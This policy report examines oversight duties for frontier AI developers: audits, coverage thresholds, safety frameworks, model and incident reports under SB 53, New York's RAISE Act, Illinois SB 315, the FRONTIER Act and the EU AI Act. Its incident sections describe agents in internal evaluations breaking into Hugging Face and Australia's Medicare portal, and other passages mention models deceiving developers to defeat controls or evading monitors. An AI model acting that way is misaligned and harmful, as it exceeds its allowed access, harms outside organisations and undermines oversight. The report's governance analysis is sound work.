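# Oversight of Advanced AI Models: What Evaluation, Reporting and Governance Duties Would Require of Developers

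## What oversight of AI models means and who does it

Oversight of AI models is any arrangement in which someone other than the people building a model examines the model or its developer, and can act, or prompt others to act, on what they find. The term covers very different arrangements. For example, one company might have its own staff test a new model for dangerous abilities and publish the results on the day of release, while another might not be allowed to release a similar model until someone else has tested it.

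The first company follows usual industry practice. Developers often release a model with a "system card", a report that mentions test results but can give little detail about how the company reached them, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. This is oversight in a thin sense, because outside readers see only what the company chose to publish.

The United States does not yet require developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The White House briefly considered such a requirement in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model able to find software vulnerabilities in very large numbers. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes this episode in *Toward a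 Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules. The order that President Trump signed in June let companies decide whether to give the government early access to their models.

### Four questions

The two companies in the example could run exactly the same tests. What differs is who runs them and what happens afterwards. Four questions bring this out, and they work for any form of oversight:

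1. What does the overseer examine?
2. Who does the examining?
3. Who learns the result?
4. What follows from a bad finding?

An examiner may look at a model's abilities, its behaviour, or the company around it. A model may do well on every test even if its developer guards it so badly that a thief could copy it. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI auditing, and his co-authors therefore want outsiders to examine whole organisations. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of checking one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. It also points out that a model can do harm without ever going on sale, because companies use their own models internally.

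Choosing who oversees a model involves a trade-off. A developer's employees know the most about the model, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. Outsiders do not face that pressure but often cannot see enough. According to the same paper, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. It therefore helps to ask who pays an examiner and what the examiner is allowed to see.

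Companies may share results with the public or a regulator, or keep them internal. Some details are better kept private because they would help an attacker or are ordinary trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else. When details are kept secret, however, outsiders cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding.

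The fourth question matters most to a company with a launch date. Under the weakest oversight, the developer decides what to do about a bad result, while under the strongest, a public authority can fine the developer or forbid the release. Even weak oversight can help. Brundage and colleagues note that pre-release tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. But those developers had agreed to the tests, and the fixes evidently did not prevent release, so these cases provide little evidence of what a company would do if the only remedy were to shelve the product.

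SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its release. SecureBio evaluates the biology capabilities of AI models, and it published a disclosure about the conditions it worked under. On the fourth question, OpenAI was in much the same position as the self-testing company in the opening example, because no American law obliged it to bring in an evaluator and the decision to release stayed with OpenAI.

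### Evaluation, audit, assessment, licensing and self-regulation

A *model evaluation* is a set of tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Like a car crash test, it assesses the product but not the company's practices, such as how it handles complaints.

A *compliance audit* is an outside check of whether a company followed its own safety plan. For example, an inspector might compare a food plant's refrigeration logs with its written hygiene plan.

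An *adequacy assessment* is an outside judgement of whether a company's safety practices are good enough, regardless of what its plan requires. An insurer's engineer makes this kind of judgement when deciding whether a warehouse's sprinklers would contain a fire.

Under *licensing*, nobody may carry on an activity without permission from a public authority, which can refuse it. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

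Under *self-regulation*, companies write and enforce their own rules, alone or through a trade body. American film studios, for example, give their films age ratings through their own association, though no law requires it.

The distinction between a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment is the easiest of these to miss. A company that promises little and keeps its promises passes a compliance audit but may well fail an adequacy assessment. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, keeps the two separate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a yearly compliance audit for large developers and, for the very largest, an additional, continuing assessment by a private body that the government licenses. That assessor would judge whether the company has reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic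 risk, which is much harder to establish than whether the company followed a document.

Definitions of auditing vary. Brundage and colleagues use the term for both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards. An executive or a senator who supports "audits" could mean either or both.

Actual regimes also mix these forms. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is close to self-regulation in that companies design their own risk practices, but it also requires them to disclose evidence and gives government bodies a role in checking it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains this choice as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which rules written too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Licensing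 has also had supporters, including OpenAI in 2023, according to CSIS.

### Models, weights, computation and safety frameworks

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The American state laws instead use *training computation*, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model, regardless of speed. They usually set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

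A developer can count the computation used to train a model even before anyone has tested it, but computation is only a stand-in for danger, since a cleverly trained model can be very capable with modest computation. Brundage and colleagues prefer performance because it is closer to what people worry about, but somebody has to measure it first, and the measure changes every time a better model comes out.

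A model's *weights* are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model, so nearly every set of rules includes some duty to protect them from theft. Some developers publish their weights, which lets others run and alter these "open-weight" models on their own machines. An overseer who later finds a fault in such a model cannot recall the copies. The auditing scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose is mostly for models whose weights stay private.

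A *safety framework* is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk from its models, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large losses. State laws call it a "frontier AI framework", and CSIS calls it a "safety and security protocol". CSIS compared nine texts, including state bills, the European code and a proposal from Anthropic, and found that all of them include a requirement for such a plan. Compliance audits also depend on the plan, because auditors check the company against it.

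### The examiners

Three of the bodies that examine frontier models belong to governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department, and by June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing for the British government. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and it can place a model in the strictest tier of duties even if the model's training computation falls below the usual threshold. Of the three, only the AI Office works under a law that developers must obey, while CAISI and the British institute depend on companies agreeing to have their models tested.

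The private organisations are small and mostly nonprofit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deception, including whether they hide their aims from their developers. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies how humans might lose control of AI systems. Transluce is a nonprofit AI research group. Its head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry body. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards for auditing AI companies. It supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

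This field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although it notes that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim. The most detailed case for outside audits therefore comes partly from people whose organisations might carry out those audits or write the standards for them. That does not make the case wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

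States are adding their own examiners. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that New York has set up an office, DIGIT, to run its frontier AI law, and a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems independently. California has adopted what its governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

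### The instruments

Much of the law on frontier AI has passed but does not yet apply. Of the instruments in the table below, only the EU's AI Act and SB 53 placed legal duties on frontier developers at the start of December 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act applies from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register with the state by that day and that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

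Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as the first state AI law to require developers to hire independent auditors. State disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, which summaries often give as the starting date for the whole law. The safety framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

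The FRONTIER Act is the least settled item. The bill has six sponsors from both parties and went to House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan, one of its two lead authors, published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but no new bill text had followed a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

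Some of the voluntary instruments are closely tied to binding law. The EU's Code of Practice is optional, but it spells out measures for meeting duties that the AI Act imposes in broad terms. The June 2026 executive order gives instructions to federal agencies, but companies can choose not to take part, as Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", according to the law firm Pillsbury. The pledge that seven companies made at the White House in 2023, described in The Verge's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly*, is not tied to any statute.

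| Instrument | Date | Place | Binding or voluntary | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | United States | Voluntary | Pledge by seven companies; no legal force |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | International | Voluntary | Pledge by 20 companies; no legal force |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | European Union | Binding | In force; Commission able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
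| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | July 2025 | European Union | Voluntary | In use by the companies that signed it |
| SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | California | Binding | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | New York | Binding | Applies from 1 January 2027; registration open |
| Executive order on early access to models | 2 June 2026 | United States | Voluntary for companies | Signed; participation optional |
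| SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Illinois | Binding | First duties from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | United States | Binding if enacted | Not law; in House committee, revision under way |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | United States | Voluntary | Signed by executives of six companies; no legal force |

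## Which companies and models the duties cover

An oversight law can assign duties based on the model, the company that builds it, or the way someone uses it. Suppose a hospital buys access to a general-purpose model and uses it to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Under a model-based law, the developer has duties because the model crossed a technical threshold. Under a company-based law, it has duties because of its own size or spending, whatever this model is like. A use-based law would also cover the hospital, since sorting patients badly can hurt them.

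Most American frontier AI laws combine a test of the model with a test of the company. The way they combine the two tests determines whether the laws cover some of the strongest models of 2026.

### The argument for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that coverage should depend first on the company. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House science office. Their argument begins with what they see as failings in the alternatives.

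Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use-based rules impose compliance costs on every business that adopts AI. Some businesses decide not to adopt it as a result, so developers are hurt too because they lose customers. Model-based rules avoid this problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think they regulate the wrong thing. A modern AI system may combine several models with other software, and its abilities depend partly on how much computing power it has while running, so the properties of any one model reveal less than they used to. Technical thresholds also go out of date quickly, and the two doubt that a regulator could easily keep them current.

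American regulators supervise banks and insurers as firms because risky financial products change faster than anyone can write rules for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the same approach would suit frontier AI, where five to ten American companies spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on each generation of systems. A law could cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computation passes a set amount. It could then address dangers not tied to any single model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's internal safety systems or a rival stealing its training methods.

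One objection is that a small company might build something dangerous. Governor Newsom raised it when he vetoed SB 1047, California's stricter 2024 bill, warning that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He was criticising a model-based law, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a spending test. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent only $6 million training its R1 model. CSIS notes that the computing behind R1 seems to have cost much more once earlier experiments are counted. This helps Ball and Ramakrishnan's case, because a test of total spending would include those experiments, though such a test would still miss a developer whose total spending was low.

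A spending test can also cover too many companies. A carmaker could spend billions on AI for driving without building anything like a frontier model. An inspector would also still have to judge which of a covered company's models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They want company characteristics to decide who is covered, and they leave room for requirements about particular models after that.

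### Where the laws draw the line

The table compares the coverage tests in several laws and bills, including two bills not yet discussed in this report. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. Michigan's HB 4668 is still at an early stage.

| Law or bill | Test of the model | Test of the company |
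|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ training operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | Same | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | Same | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
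| RAISE Act (New York, final version) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act: basic duties | At least 10²³ operations | None |
| EU AI Act: strictest duties | At least 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Michigan HB 4668 | More than $5 million in computing for the model | More than $100 million in computing for all models over 12 months |

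Illinois's SB 315 is similar in structure to the California and New York laws, according to CSIS, but it also puts obligations on outside evaluators.

Under the text of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer must meet every duty that applies to a smaller one, plus additional duties. Revenue and spending include those of affiliates, so a company cannot get under a threshold by splitting itself up. The count of training operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Developers now do much of their work at this stage.

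Whether the threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations determines which companies and models are covered. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, were above 10²⁶ and that around fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS, which reported these estimates, concluded that the California and New York rules would in practice cover only those three models and their two developers, while all eighteen or so would fall into the EU's strictest tier.

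### Strong models below the line

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably fewer.

Anthropic has clarified that the figure already includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That seems the most likely reading, though Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

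The shortfall arose partly because forecasts did not come true. In March 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that future ones would be "much bigger", according to a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Training methods then improved fast enough that the company could build better models without always crossing that threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that pace held for two years, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the threshold for the EU's strictest duties.

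Suppose a Claude model used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but at least one other Anthropic model crossed it and the company passes the revenue and spending tests for the top tier. What would the Act require for the first model?

Anthropic as a company would then have to register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation. It would keep these duties even if it built only smaller models from then on, because the bill covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model and sets no end date for that coverage.

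These duties apply to the smaller model only weakly, if at all. The framework has to cover each *frontier* model, so Anthropic could leave the smaller one out, and an auditor checking the company against its own framework would have no grounds to object. The verification organisation is more likely to notice a problem, since it examines governance and risk monitoring across the company and can demand the records it reasonably needs. But it weighs a frontier model's benefits against that model's catastrophic risk, a standard that does not clearly cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

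Other duties would miss the model completely:

- Anthropic would not have to publish a report on it at release.
- The theft of its weights, or a loss of control over it, would not count as a critical safety incident, because the definition of each depends on the words "frontier model".
- The Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it on its own account. An order against a larger model would, however, extend to any later model that a developer trained substantially on the larger one's outputs, however little computation that took.

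Anthropic might well include the smaller model in its framework voluntarily. If none of its models had crossed 10²⁶, it would not be a frontier developer and would have no duties under the bill, however many billions it had spent. The money tests apply only to companies that have already passed the computation test.

The regulator could not fix this, because Section 3(f) allows the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to increase the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not to reduce them. Reducing them would take a new act of Congress. The same section requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, and to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the thresholds. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds every two years and decide whether to increase them.

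The one-way design makes more sense as an answer to an older worry, that computing would get cheaper until a fixed threshold covered ordinary models. Critics of SB 1047 made this argument, and its drafters added a $100 million cost test in response. The possibility that the best models would fall below the threshold got less attention. A power to move the threshold in either direction would address both problems.

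### Other ways to decide who is covered

The most obvious alternative is to test what models can do. Kaplan's post contains evidence for this approach, although its subject is a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits on AI development partly on *pretraining loss*. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally.

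According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news account of the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

The same comparison suggests a problem with the computation threshold. Epoch placed three models above 10²⁶ operations, including GPT-4.5 but not o3. If Epoch's estimates are right, the American threshold covers the weaker of the two models but not the stronger.

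Capability tests also have a weakness, because a developer that wanted to stay outside the law would have a reason not to test its model thoroughly. Kaplan warns that developers can game any single measure once a limit depends on it, so he would combine capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the company.

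Spending on a single model is easier to verify than capability, because invoices record it. But a spending threshold has the same flaw as a computation threshold, since better methods make the same model cheaper to build. Michigan's bill partly avoids this by setting a low threshold for spending on the individual model and a much higher one for the developer's total spending on computing. That seems aimed at cases like DeepSeek's, where a cheap final model followed a lot of expensive work.

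A company test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would handle the Claude case best. It would cover Anthropic's models because of the kind of company Anthropic is and how much it spends, and no single training run would matter much. This would require little change to the FRONTIER Act, which already includes revenue and spending tests. Congress would mainly have to let a company qualify on those tests alone, then apply the duties to its most capable models regardless of how much computation was used to train them.

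This still leaves the problem of a small developer with a dangerous model. In the EU, the AI Office can address this by designating a model that falls below the threshold. California considered a much slower process for SB 53, in which the Attorney General would have reported the danger to the legislature and waited for a new law, but legislators dropped it. An official has to notice a model before it can be designated, and that may be most of the difficulty with models that few people have heard of.

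### Models that companies use and test internally

All of these tests were easier to apply when a model's main effects began with its release. Developers now give unreleased or newly released models a large share of their own research work. Anthropic published figures on this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development and contributes to more than 90% of it. Anthropic examined the activity of more than 30,000 agents running at the same time on its internal platform. Its monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000.

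That rate is low, but across more than a billion decisions it comes to over 20,000 blocked actions, and the figure includes only what the monitors caught. An oversight law that applied only after a model's release would not cover any of this activity.

The FRONTIER Act is fairly strong on internal use. A safety framework must cover how the company decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. Large developers must send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The verification organisation's work and the Secretary's emergency power also cover internal use. All of these provisions apply only to models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

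A 2026 breach is a good test of the different clauses. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, the incident began during an internal evaluation that prompts models to use software weaknesses to gain access in advanced ways. The agent used a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was testing for a dangerous ability, as most people want developers to do, and the test harmed another company.

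California's SB 53 did not cover the first rogue AI hacks. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

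Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the bill would probably not cover the breach. It applies to systems that a company offers to third parties, and OpenAI had not offered this one to anybody. An unreleased model also cannot have earned the required $500 million in the previous year. Finally, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. A regulator could reply that the intrusion happened on Hugging Face's systems, where nobody had agreed to a test. That is a reasonable reading of the testing clause, but the other two obstacles would remain.

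**The FRONTIER Act.** If the model was above 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI would have to report a "loss of control" even though it had kept the model private. The bill does not define that term, so OpenAI could argue that the agent did what the evaluation prompted it to do, only in the wrong place. But an agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another organisation seems to fit the ordinary meaning of the words better.

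The bill's exception for testing is narrow. It applies to models that deceive their developer to get around its controls during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. The loss-of-control clause has no similar exception. The breach would fall under the catastrophic-harm clause only if it had caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the model was below the threshold, the company would have nothing to report under any clause.

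**The EU AI Act.** The EU's lower computation threshold makes a model like this one more likely to be in the strictest tier. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Lawyers dispute how far this exemption goes. Read plainly, it covers an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, and OpenAI's case is strongest there.

The same article withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data. That sounds like a planned trial, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agent on Hugging Face, although the agent did attack a live platform. The exemption might therefore protect a company whose test escapes by accident more than one that runs a careful trial in public, which is unlikely to have been the aim. The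 EU's case would be easier if the agent also relied on models already on the market, because the exemption ends once a model is on the market.

Lawmakers could exempt testing from release duties while still covering any harm a test does to outsiders. Developers need room to provoke dangerous behaviour in private, and treating every alarming test result as an incident would discourage them from looking for it. This reason for the exemption no longer applies once an agent reaches somebody else's computers.

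California may go further and regulate work inside companies. In November Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel, and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that they include independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes this limit as a cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research done by AI.

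These are proposals to a legislature that returns on 7 December. They would attach duties to an activity, so they could apply to a small or unreleased model. To enforce such a cap, however, the state would have to know how each company divides up its computing. The panel therefore wants developers to disclose how much they use to automate AI development. Anthropic's September figures show that a company can produce these kinds of numbers, but Anthropic chose what to measure and did the measuring itself.

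## Published safety plans, model reports and incident reports

Suppose a frontier developer publishes a plan in January for managing catastrophic risk. In May it releases a model with a report on its testing. In June one of its agents breaks into a stranger's computers, and the company reports the incident to a government office. The three documents have different readers and different rules about what the company may leave out, though people call them all "transparency". The public can read at least part of the plan and the model report. The incident report normally goes to the government in confidence.

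California's SB 53 is the only American law that already imposes all three duties on frontier developers. New York and Illinois followed its model, and section 4 of the FRONTIER Act uses much of its wording. The differences are mostly in a few phrases, some of which affect whether anyone learns of an accident.

### The safety framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the measures the company takes when a model crosses one, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

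SB 53 requires large developers to "comply with" their safety plans as well as publish them, so a developer that breaks its own plan also breaks the law. But the developer writes the plan, and SB 53 only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each topic.

A developer that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, and to hold back any that scores above a stated level, gives the Attorney General something definite to enforce. A promise of "appropriate" testing leaves very little to enforce, so a cautious lawyer would prefer it. Researchers, journalists and customers can criticise a vague framework once it is public, which gives developers some reason to be specific, but they cannot make the company rewrite it.

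New York's wording is a little stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics, which might give the state an argument against the second plan. The FRONTIER Act would go further. According to the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year.

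Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice send their frameworks to the AI Office. They publish a summary only where publication would help to assess or reduce systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. European officials may therefore see more than Californian officials do, but the European public is entitled to see less than the Californian public.

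### The model report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

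The law does not require any specific tests. The summaries cover assessments that the company carried out under its own framework, so a framework that calls for few tests leads to a short report. The company must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the release. If it does both at once, outsiders learn the reasons for the release too late to influence the decision.

The FRONTIER Act keeps this timing but requires the same report contents from all frontier developers. This is probably less strict on small companies than it looks, because the report must cover assessments made under the developer's framework, and only large developers need to have one. A small developer might therefore have nothing to report under that heading. The bill also lets a company delay publication when it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary receives the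 report by the time of that release.

The European Code expects a signatory's model report to explain to the AI Office why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable, and to supply the evidence. An American developer can meet American requirements by reporting what it tested and found, without defending the conclusion that the model was safe enough to release.

### Risk from models used internally

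The American laws require a model report only once a third party gets the model for use, so no report covers a model that a company keeps to itself. For internal models, the laws instead require large developers to send the government confidential summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. In California, these summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 lets the company replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the office in writing. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act require the agency to agree first. The two state laws refer to a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, which leaves it unclear what a company must submit if it has not made one. The FRONTIER Act refers to "an assessment", which reads more like an instruction to carry one out. None of the three specifies how long or detailed the summary must be.

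### Redactions and false statements

All three American texts allow a developer to redact parts of its published documents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow redactions needed to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material. It must also keep the full version for five years, but neither law requires it to send that version to the state.

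The FRONTIER Act adds protection of the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" as a ground for redaction. The phrase is broad, because safety frameworks mostly describe such mechanisms. In return, the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of everything published. I think this trade is good for oversight, because at least one outside reader could check whether a redaction protected a secret or only hid something embarrassing.

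California's rule on false statements is broader than the FRONTIER Act's. SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules apply wherever the company makes the statement. The FRONTIER Act's rule covers only the model report, and only statements that the developer knowingly gets wrong or uses to create a false impression. Both laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

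Suppose a chief executive says in a television interview that outsiders test all of the company's models for help with weapons, when they tested only one. SB 53 could cover the statement if a court found it material, but the FRONTIER Act's rule could not, because the executive did not make it in a model report. A harder case is a report that truthfully says "we found no evidence" of a dangerous ability after one weak test, because the report may be accurate and still mislead readers. Both texts could in principle cover this, but a prosecutor would need to know how weak the test was, and the published summary may not include that information.

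### What counts as an incident, and how fast a company must report it

For incident reports, the definition matters more than the deadline. The table sets out both.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Theft of weights or loss of control, if it causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
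| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours as in SB 53 | The state's frontier AI office; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours in the most urgent cases | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
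| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Any theft of weights; any loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception as in SB 53 | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident occurred; 24 hours as in SB 53 | Under Secretary of Commerce; in 24-hour cases, law enforcement |

The Illinois deadlines and recipients come from the Illinois Senate Democrats.

Theft of a frontier model's weights is one of the events that safety frameworks exist to prevent, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the developer to file an incident report only if the theft leads to death or injury. By the time that happens, the thief may have had the model for a year. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both theft and loss of control, and I think this is its most useful change to the approach in the state laws.

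### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal evaluation in which it asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and broke in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

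- **19 June:** The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 in the morning, Australian time. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
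- **11 September:** Staff noticed the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the weakness was real.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to OpenAI's message, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

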